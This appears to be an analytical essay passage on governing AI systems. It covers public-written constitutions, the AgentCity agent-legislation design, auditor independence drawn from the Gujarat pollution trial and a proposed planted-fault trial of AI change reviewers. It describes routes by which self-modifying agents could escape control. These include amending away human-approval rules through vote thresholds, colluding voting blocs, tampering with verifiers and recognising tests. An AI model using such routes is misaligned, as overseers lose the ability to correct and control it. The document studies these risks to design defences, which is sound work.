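| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

The two human ratings are Elo scores. A gap of 22 points means people would prefer the higher-rated model about 53% of the time. The difference in harmlessness is small, and Huang and colleagues call it only just statistically significant, whereas Anthropic reported in 2023 that it was not significant.

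When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public's text explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

These results are good evidence that a company can let the public write the principles without making a model less capable. They are much weaker evidence that the model followed those principles, because Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure how closely it did. They also trained both models on the same prompts, some of which had little to do with the public's principles, and Anthropic calls this a likely mistake.

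### What the public did not decide

The organisers decided who counted as the public. They also wrote 21 example statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution, and chose which submissions to remove. They removed one that would have barred people with a criminal record from using AI. Many would agree with that decision, but the participants did not get to vote on it.

Participants did not rank the principles either, so the model had to resolve any conflicts between them. For example, a principle that favours clear, direct answers can conflict with one against stating anything without high confidence.

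Some of the most important choices concerned the training. Early versions of both models would answer "hey" with an apology for their inappropriate and harmful earlier responses, because the training gave too much weight to examples of harmlessness. Anthropic then reduced that weight, which changed the models' behaviour conspicuously without changing either constitution. Whoever controls the scoring therefore holds much of the power to write the rules, as with the Darwin Gödel Machine's benchmarks.

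Anthropic doubts that the team could have trained the models without working very closely with the method's original developers. An outside group that wrote an entire constitution would therefore still depend on the operator to put it into effect. The public's principles also covered only a chatbot's answers. Huang and colleagues note that their process did not cover a company's organisational or governance decisions, which would include whether a model may help build its successor.

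### Who writes the companies' documents now

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude on January 21, 2026. Fortune (2026) contrasts it with the 2023 version, a list of principles, some drawn from United Nations documents. The new text explains Anthropic's reasons at length, so that Claude can apply broad principles to unfamiliar situations.

Employees again did most of the writing. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists two lead authors, three other people, "several Claude models" and many other contributors. Outsiders served as reviewers, and Willison counted fifteen of them in the acknowledgements, including two Catholic clergymen. Reviewers could point out mistakes and omissions, but the arrangement gave them no vote on the text.

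The wider public saw the document only after it had shaped a model already in use. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts how a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce much of it in late 2025. Amanda Askell, one of the document's lead authors, then confirmed that Anthropic had used it in training.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In August 2025 the company reported that it had asked about 1,000 people around the world to judge model answers, compared their views with the Model Spec and changed some passages. At both companies, outsiders could influence the text, but the operator kept the power to write and change it.

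The credit to Claude models is unusual because Anthropic uses the constitution to train later versions of Claude. Models bound by the constitution have therefore helped write the rules for their successors. This help does not transfer power to the models as long as people understand the draft and decide what to keep.

### AgentCity: one law from proposal to enforcement

A constitution written by one company cannot govern agents that belong to many owners. In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose letting such agents make their own laws, with ordinary software carrying them out and humans judging disputes and punishing violations. The laws are smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on a blockchain (a public record shared by many computers). Every agent has a registered human owner, who deposits money and can lose it if the agent misbehaves.

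Suppose several delivery firms share a depot, and their agents need a plan for loading the vans by 6 a.m. Under the design, a law for this task would go through these steps:

1. An agent proposes the task with a budget of $500, and at least five agents sponsor the proposal.
2. A clerk agent, which the system provides, publishes data on past performance. The agents take a straw poll and then debate for up to three rounds in random order.
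3. At least 60% of the agents vote, and each ranks all the competing proposals. A proposal that beats every other one in head-to-head comparisons wins, even if another has more first choices.
4. Software checks the winner against the constitution. It rejects a proposal that exceeds the permitted budget, for example, or that asks for skills the agents lack.
5. A second clerk agent fills in a contract template, and software confirms that every term matches the proposal.
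6. Agents bid for the work, and the best bid wins the contract.
7. The winning agent does the work and submits a cryptographic fingerprint of its log, so that it cannot rewrite the log later without detection.
8. Other software looks for unusual behaviour, checks the result and can freeze the task. A panel of at least five people can then lift the freeze or punish the owner.

The default formula for bids gives quality 60% of the weight and price 40%:

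score = 0.6 × reputation × skill match + 0.4 × (1 − price ÷ budget)

If both bidders have exactly the right skills, an agent with a reputation of 0.8 that bids $400 scores 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56. An agent with a reputation of 0.5 that bids $250 scores 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50 and loses despite its lower price.

The vote has weaknesses that matter when owners compete. Each agent gets one vote, so owners who can afford deposits for more agents get more votes. The system flags agents that submit suspiciously similar rankings, since they may be conspiring. But it could wrongly flag agents that vote alike because they are built on the same language model, and it could miss conspirators who are careful to vary their rankings. Ruan and Zhang accept that small or occasional conspiracies may go unnoticed.

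### What has been tested

By April 2026 Ruan and Zhang had completed only pilot studies.

| | Pilots | Planned experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 5 | 200 in the first, 50 to 1,000 in the second |
| Contracts | Imitations written in Python | Smart contracts on a test blockchain |
| Findings | The experiment was feasible, and different forms of governance led to measurably different results | None reported yet |

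The first planned experiment will compare four arrangements, ranging from no rules to the full system, in 40 runs of 200 rounds each. Halfway through each run, the researchers will add 15 hostile agents, five of which will vote as a bloc. A pilot with only five agents could not test whether the system finds such a bloc among many agents.

Ruan and Zhang preregistered 23 hypotheses for this experiment and the results that would refute them, which will make it harder to present a failure as a success. But the experiment will use fixed rules in place of human judges, so even a good result would not show that people could do the job. The discussion section of *AgentCity* already includes the claim that "our results suggest" the approach is viable, although the results section contains no results from the main experiments.

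### Do agents make good rules for themselves?

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) reports results from a smaller experiment. It compared groups of six agents that voted on their own rules with groups given rules from outside, which an automated search had found in advance by trying many versions. A third set of groups had no constitution.

One setting was a public goods game. In each round every agent receives 10 tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by a fixed number and divides it equally among the agents. With a multiplier of 1.5 and six agents, each token contributed returns 1.5 tokens to the group but only 0.25 to the contributor, so each agent is better off keeping its tokens. With a multiplier of 0.75, the group loses a quarter of every token contributed, so nobody should contribute.

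The researchers found the outside rules at a multiplier of 1.5 and left them unchanged when they lowered it. They scored each group on productivity, survival and harm, with a maximum of about 0.60:

| Multiplier | No constitution | Agents' own rules | Outside rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The outside rules required agents to contribute all their tokens and to punish anyone who gave less. These rules worked best when cooperation created value and worst when it destroyed value. The agents that wrote their own rules could see the multiplier and adapted to it. In a separate trading game, neither kind of rule made a significant difference.

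Niranjani and colleagues stress that none of the 30 self-governing groups in their main comparison proposed punishment, which they attribute to a reluctance to make rules that punish members. But only ten of those groups played the public goods game, where agents could pay to punish one another, and the examples of self-written rules include a 5% penalty for low contributions. The agents did write penalties into their rules, but they did not ask one another to pay to enforce them.

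Human groups often do better. Ruan and Zhang cite experiments by the political economist Elinor Ostrom in which people sharing a resource got 37% of the possible benefit without communication, and 97 to 100% when they could talk repeatedly and impose their own sanctions. The six-agent experiment used a single language model, so other models might behave more like Ostrom's participants. Until someone shows that they do, it seems sensible to leave enforcement to software and humans, as AgentCity does.

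### Two tiers of rules and an independent verifier

The public goods game also shows why some rules should be easy to change. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, published in July, builds this idea into a proposal for buildings, where agents may act for tenants, landlords and energy companies with conflicting interests. He divides the rules into two tiers:

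- **Ordinary rules**, such as energy tariffs and comfortable temperature ranges, which the parties can revise cheaply when conditions change.
- **Constitutional rules**, which bind every agent, govern how the parties make ordinary rules and require a more demanding procedure to amend.

Ghoroghi treats the difficulty of amending each rule as something to design. For example, the parties might let a simple majority change the price of heating at peak times, but require a near-unanimous vote to remove a minimum temperature for bedrooms. Ghoroghi notes that existing theories do not cover how difficult amending each rule should be.

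A verifier independent of every agent would enforce both tiers. It would use a digital twin, a computer model of the building that sensors keep up to date. If the landlord's agent tried to switch off the heating on a freezing night, the verifier would predict the bedroom temperature and block the command before it reached the boiler. A fine, by contrast, works only if the agent or its owner cares about the money.

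Ghoroghi acknowledges that the verifier can be wrong, because sensors drift and models contain errors. He wants it to report its uncertainty and give reasons, and he wants people to be able to appeal. He leaves open who should audit it. The proposal is a research agenda, so there is no evidence yet that it works in a building.

### Why the rule for changing rules matters most

A self-modifying system can get around a safety rule by breaking it, which a verifier might detect, or by getting the rule changed and then complying. The second way leaves no violation to detect, so the system's other safeguards are only as strong as the procedure for amending them.

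Suppose agents need 80% of the votes to abolish a rule that a person must approve every change to their code. If a simple majority can change the voting thresholds, 51% of the agents can lower that threshold to 51% and then abolish human approval. The rule for changing thresholds therefore needs at least as much protection as the strictest rule it applies to.

Harmful amendments are also more likely to pass if agents can propose them faster than people can. Suppose a review procedure has a 1% chance of accepting each harmful amendment, independently of the others. If people propose one harmful amendment a year, the chance that it passes is 1%. If agents propose 100 a year, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A limit on the number of proposals, or a delay before an amendment takes effect, would protect the rules without requiring better reviewers.

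Self-modification can also change the voters faster than an ordinary electorate changes. If an agent keeps its vote after rewriting its own code, a change that spreads through the population could quickly create a majority for an amendment that the earlier versions would have rejected.

AgentCity avoids much of this danger by leaving the higher rules to humans. Agents can make laws about particular tasks, but they cannot amend the constitution, the voting procedure or the formula for their own reputations. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that this limits how far the agents govern themselves, but for self-modifying agents this limit is probably the best feature of the design. It does not protect against the humans who control the rules. Anthropic, for example, used its own amendment procedure to remove its pledge to pause.

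The clerk agents and the verifier need the same protection. Ruan and Zhang assume that the clerks are trustworthy and do not analyse what would happen if an attacker took one over. In Ghoroghi's building, anyone who retrained the digital twin to predict warmer bedrooms would in effect lower the minimum temperature without an amendment. Updates to the verifier should therefore go through the constitutional procedure, or at least through people who have no stake in the result.

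### Do the checks fail together?

All these designs assume that humans can understand enough to judge. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government have always relied on this assumption without stating it, since those who govern and those they govern have had roughly comparable minds.

His example is a central bank. Its reasoning may be hard to follow, but legislators can still question its governor, compare inflation with the target and appoint someone else next time. One check can be weak while the others still work. If an AI system were far more capable than its overseers, they might be unable to follow its reasoning, evaluate its answers or tell when to replace it. Three previously independent checks would then fail for the same reason, much as reviewers with a shared blind spot all miss the same harmful change.

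Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot see from reasoning they could not follow even if they saw all of it. Better tools may solve the first problem, but the second would remain, and he thinks it calls for new political theory, not just better institutions.

His argument concerns a hypothetical superintelligence that governs people within set limits. No such system exists, and human overseers can still catch many of the mistakes that today's agents make. But he expects the same pattern wherever the gap in ability grows faster than the tools for understanding AI. Self-modifying systems could widen that gap quickly.

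The public constitution would be vulnerable because it is easier to agree that an AI should be honest than to check whether it is. In 2023, Huang and colleagues could not directly measure honesty even in a small model. With a far more capable model, the public might still write the rule but have no way to tell whether it had any effect.

AgentCity is only partly protected. Its central idea is that humans can read the laws the agents have made, even though they can't see the agents' reasoning. But reading 10,000 contracts does not tell a person what they will do in combination. The human panel would need AI to summarise them, and would then depend on the kind of system it is supposed to judge. Spending limits and automatic freezes would be more reliable because they apply even if nobody understands why an agent acted. They could still fail if a more capable agent found a flaw in the software.

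Ghoroghi's verifier is the best of these, at least for buildings, because a tenant with a thermometer can tell that a bedroom is too cold without understanding anything about the agents. Rost similarly suggests confining a superintelligent authority to areas where people can judge it by results. AI research fits that condition poorly, because no comparable measurement shows whether a change to the training code will make the next model less honest, and the results may appear only after that model has helped build another.

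Rost suggests that several AI systems with different objectives could check one another. This would remove the single point of failure, but Ruan and Zhang warn that checkers built on the same language model will tend to make the same mistakes. Models from different developers would be better, although someone still has to decide which is right when they disagree. A person can check whether a line of code sends data to an outside server, but if the models disagree about whether a new training method will make the successor deceptive, the person may have no better option than to trust one of them.

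## A randomised trial of auditor independence

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. It used repeat measurements to test whether auditors become more honest when the companies they audit no longer choose or pay them. A claim about pollution is easier to check than one about a model's honesty, because a second team can return to the factory and measure again.

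### How plants bought their audits

From 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential for pollution had to submit a yearly audit to the state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, usually a private firm. The auditor was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases.

The scheme had formal safeguards. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But prices suggested that many auditors skipped the work. Plants reported paying 24,000 rupees (about $480) on average, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. An auditor who had agreed on the result in advance could skip the measurements and charge less than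 an honest competitor.

### What the researchers changed

The study covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. A lottery put 233 of them under a reformed system, and the other 240 kept the usual one. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per audit from a common pool, which the researchers had raised for the study.
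3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took unannounced measurements at some of the plants under the usual system. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements under both systems.

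| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat measurements in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of readings for airborne particles were over the limit, while the colleges found that 59% were. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants but did not end them. Auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit.

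Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it worked under the reform. The improvement therefore did not come only from attracting more honest firms.

### What happened to pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reform (standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to, gives the reduction as 28%.

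The average depends heavily on a few very dirty plants. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in waste water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could also be due to chance.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator seldom imposed its harshest sanctions on plants that slightly exceeded a limit. But when a reading was more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's utilities. The plants that reduced their pollution were therefore the dirtiest ones, which risked the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly.

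### Which part of the reform worked?

Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each part of the reform contributed, because every plant under it got all the parts together. They had too few plants to test the parts separately, and some parts would probably do little alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors known to be lenient would still have an advantage, even with repeat measurements. Without repeat measurements, a randomly assigned auditor could take the fee and a bribe and invent the readings.

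Reported pollution at plants under the reform jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, after allowing for the trends in both groups. This suggests that the bonus made reports more accurate, but the researchers did not randomise its start date, so another change at the same time could have contributed.

Nobody appears to have repeated the Gujarat trial directly. The closest later test comes from Italy, where mayors used to choose the auditors who reviewed their towns' budgets. In 2011 the national government switched to random assignment, which took effect in each town when its auditor's term ended. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compared towns that switched early with those that had not yet switched. Debt repayments rose by 9% and net budget surpluses by 8%, mainly because towns collected more property tax.

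The Italian reform changed fewer things at once than the one in Gujarat, so it is better evidence on the effects of appointment. Before it, 57% of auditors won a second term, and 7% shared a surname with a local politician. Both figures fell to about 1%. But as well as changing how auditors were selected, the reform brought in new auditors and required experience for work in larger towns. According to Vannutelli, the effects were larger where auditors had been at greater risk of capture by the mayor and where they had more expertise, so a lottery among unqualified auditors would presumably achieve less.

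Randomness is less useful for choosing what to inspect. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a companion experiment in Gujarat that doubled the rate of inspections at some plants and assigned the extra ones at random. Compliance improved only slightly. The paper's simulations suggest that inspections of plants the regulator chooses reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. By analogy, a lottery could decide which evaluator goes to which AI company, but the evaluator should then be free to investigate whatever looks suspicious.

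Gujarat later adopted much of the reform. 3ie (2019), an impact-evaluation funder that supported the study, reports that the regulator approved the reform in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, and plants pay a fixed price. India's national rules, issued in August 2025, also assign auditors at random, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the national system will also need pooled fees. These decisions show that governments consider the reform practical, but not whether it had the same effect outside the trial.

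### What carries over to AI

AI evaluators can face the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on designing AI audits, cites the trial in arguing that the audited company should ideally neither select nor pay its auditor. The results from audit firms that worked under both systems suggest that choosing evaluators with a good reputation is not enough, because the same people may report differently when the client controls their next contract.

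Auditors can depend on companies for access as well as money. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, but it needs their permission to gain access, and paying auditors from a common pool would not change that. In Gujarat, the law required the audit, and a plant under the reform could not refuse its assigned auditor. Even so, more than a quarter of the plants in each group filed no report in the first year, some because they disputed that the rule applied to them.

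The repeat measurements are harder to copy in AI oversight. Gujarat's limit for airborne particles is 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and two competent teams with the same equipment should get similar readings. The risk from a self-modifying AI system has no agreed unit or measuring instrument, and the operator may have changed the system before a second team arrives, so two competent and honest assessors may disagree about whether the risk is low or high.

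A second team can still reliably check some parts of an AI assessment. If the operator keeps an exact copy of the version under review, with its logs and test data, the team can repeat a benchmark or count how many agent sessions the monitoring covered. An evaluator's pay could depend on accuracy on these facts. Paying for accuracy in the overall risk judgement would be a mistake, because evaluators would earn most by predicting the second team's conclusion, which would encourage them to share its blind spots.

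Honest AI audits may also do less to change behaviour than Gujarat's did. The regulator there had cut off utilities to about 10% of the plants at least once in the year before the study, so their owners knew it would act on a bad report. Under the Illinois audit law, a bad report can lead to a fine at most. The Gujarat reform gave better information to a regulator with real power, and better information may have little effect where no such regulator exists.

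### Paying assessors from a common fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes something close to the Gujarat payment reform. Leading AI companies would contribute to an AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could provide the initial funding.

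Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In mid-2025, that spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion for the top companies, so each would have contributed roughly $10 million to $50 million. The contributions would grow automatically as companies invested more.

A levy on capital spending could miss companies that rent their computing power. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases for the year to September 2027, for example, come to $70.7 billion. If the levy counted these payments, Anthropic would owe about $35 million. If it counted only equipment the company buys, Anthropic might owe much less.

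The plan covers the first two parts of the Gujarat package, selection and payment, but the fund would choose the assessors itself rather than by lottery. If companies provide most of the money and can threaten to withdraw it, the fund's managers may avoid assessors the companies dislike. A lottery among qualified assessors would remove that discretion, and a law could make the contributions compulsory.

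Koivula and Tlaie are less specific about checking the assessors' work. They mention the principle that two people should check important decisions, but they do not propose repeating assessments or paying assessors for accuracy. The Gujarat researchers thought higher pay without monitoring would have changed little, since auditors could have kept the extra money. AI assessors may care more about their reputations, but the fund should still set aside part of its budget to repeat some of their work.

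Koivula and Tlaie want assessors to rotate after a set period so that they do not grow dependent on a company. But assessors need time to learn how a company's systems work, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for complex clients. A fixed term of several years that the company cannot shorten would give assessors that time and still require rotation.

A public body could appoint the assessors instead. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) predicts that this would reduce conflicts of interest and attract a wider range of skills, but warns that the extra bureaucracy could cause delays. Private assessors might also have less access than officials and could need security clearances. Neither approach would remove commercial ties such as Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic, so the rules would also have to exclude assessors that do other business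 with the company they assess.

Until such a fund exists, companies will continue to pay many of their own auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on other services, and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and the companies they audit. It also suggests that when the client pays for an audit, publishing the terms may improve its quality. These measures are easier to introduce than a common fund, but they leave the company free to replace a strict auditor.

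### A trial with planted faults

METR's exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI revealed real weaknesses in the companies' monitoring, but they did not compare outside reviewers with the company's own reviewers on the same material, so they cannot show how much the outsiders add. A trial could measure this if the organisers knew the right answers in advance, for example by planting the faults themselves. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar idea from economic theory, in which someone deliberately changes a situation to see whether the monitor reports it.

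At one company, the trial could work as follows:

1. An organiser who works for neither the company nor the evaluators collects 2,000 proposed changes to an AI system's code, training data or permissions, and plants a harmless fault in 200 of them. One fault might switch off the log for a dummy tool, and another might give an agent access to a folder of fake passwords. Some faults should be spread over several small edits.
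2. The organiser gives a sealed list of the faults to a third party. All the changes stay in an isolated copy of the system, so a missed fault cannot reach the real one.
3. A lottery selects two evaluator teams from a pool of qualified ones. They work separately, and neither sees the other's verdicts or the company's.
4. The company reviews the same 2,000 changes in its normal way, also without knowing where the faults are.
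5. The organiser opens the list and compares the verdicts.

Before the first review, all parties should agree in writing on what they will measure. The main outcome would be the share of planted faults that each arrangement fails to catch. They also need to record the hours each team spends and count refusals of harmless changes, because a team could catch every fault by refusing everything. The organiser should publish the results even if the company withdraws; METR's four-company pilot did not require such publication.

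The workload is manageable. At 15 minutes per change, each outside team would need 500 hours, or about two weeks for six people.

The trial would measure correlated failure directly, by counting the faults that both outside teams miss. Suppose the company's reviewers miss 60 of the 200 faults and each outside team misses 40. If the two outside teams err independently, they should miss about 8 of the same faults (0.2 × 0.2 × 200). If they miss 24 of the same faults, they share blind spots, and the second team adds much less than its individual score suggests.

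The company should also count how many of the 60 faults it missed are caught by the outsiders. If they catch 45, adding outside review reduces the share of missed faults from 30% to 7.5%. If they catch only 10, the share falls to 25%, and the company may do better to improve its own review.

Planting more faults lets the trial detect smaller differences in how often reviewers miss them. If the reviewers err independently, the difference between missing 30% and missing 20% of 200 faults has a margin of error of about plus or minus 8 percentage points. With 50 faults, the margin is about 17 points, so a 10-point difference could easily be chance.

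A larger version could also separate the effects of the changes that the Gujarat trial tested together. The company would choose an evaluator from the pool for a random half of the batches, and a lottery would choose one for the rest. The fee would be the same either way. If the evaluators chosen by the company missed more faults or reported them as less serious, the difference would come from letting the company choose.

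Planted faults are a limited test of reviewers. Reviewers who know they are in a trial may look harder than usual, although a company could reduce this by planting a few faults throughout the year. The trial's records must also stay out of the training data, or future models may learn to recognise the test. And people can plant only the kinds of faults they have thought of. A high score would show that reviewers catch hidden permissions and missing logs, but not that they can predict how a new training method will affect the next model.

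### How many organisations are enough?

A good result at one company would not show that the arrangement works elsewhere. To find out, the organisers would have to repeat the trial at other companies and decide in advance what counts as success. For example, the outside teams might have to catch at least half of the faults the company missed and refuse no more than 5% of harmless changes.

Suppose the arrangement succeeds at every organisation that tries it. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *p*ⁿ. The 95% lower bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is just 5%:

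p = 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were any lower, an unbroken run of successes would be less than 5% likely.

| Organisations tried, all successful | 95% lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 4 | 47% |
| 6 | 61% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 14 | 81% |
| 29 | 90% |

After one success, the arrangement might still fail at 19 out of 20 other organisations. Even if all four companies in METR's pilot counted as successes, the true success rate could be slightly below half. It takes 14 successes without a failure to raise the lower bound on that rate above 80%, and one failure in 14 attempts would reduce it to about 70%.

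These figures are optimistic because the formula assumes that the organisations are drawn independently and at random from one population. AI companies that volunteer for a trial are not a random sample, and they may have better security or more confidence in their safeguards than those that refuse. If the arrangement works only at companies with a strong security team, and only such companies volunteer, it could succeed 14 times out of 14 and still fail everywhere else.

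The results may also depend on one another. If the same evaluators visit every company, their skill could explain all the successes, and a less experienced team might fail. Companies that use similar models and hire from the same small group of researchers may succeed or fail together, and in the extreme case 14 such companies provide no more evidence than one.

There may not even be 14 companies at the frontier. The organisers could include ordinary firms whose coding agents rewrite their own software, such as delivery companies or banks. These are much easier to find, and a trial among them would be useful to similar firms. But a delivery company that uses a purchased model differs greatly from a company that trains its own, so combining the two groups would enlarge the sample without teaching the organisers much more about frontier developers. If every frontier developer took part, the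 organisers could count how many had succeeded without using the formula, but they still wouldn't know whether the arrangement would work at a new company or with next year's models.

Repeated tests within one company measure only how reliably the outside teams detect faults at that company. If they catch all 200 planted faults, the lower bound on their detection rate for similar faults there is 0.05^(1/200), or 98.5%. The lower bound on the share of organisations where the arrangement works is still 5%, because only one organisation has tried it. Similarly, 800 tests at four companies provide a sample of only four organisations for estimating that share.

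The repeated tests are still worth doing, especially for a system that changes itself. A company could plant new faults every few months and after each new model, keeping their difficulty as constant as possible. If the detection rate fell from 90% to 60% over three generations of models, the company would know its reviewers were falling behind, even if no other organisation had run the test.
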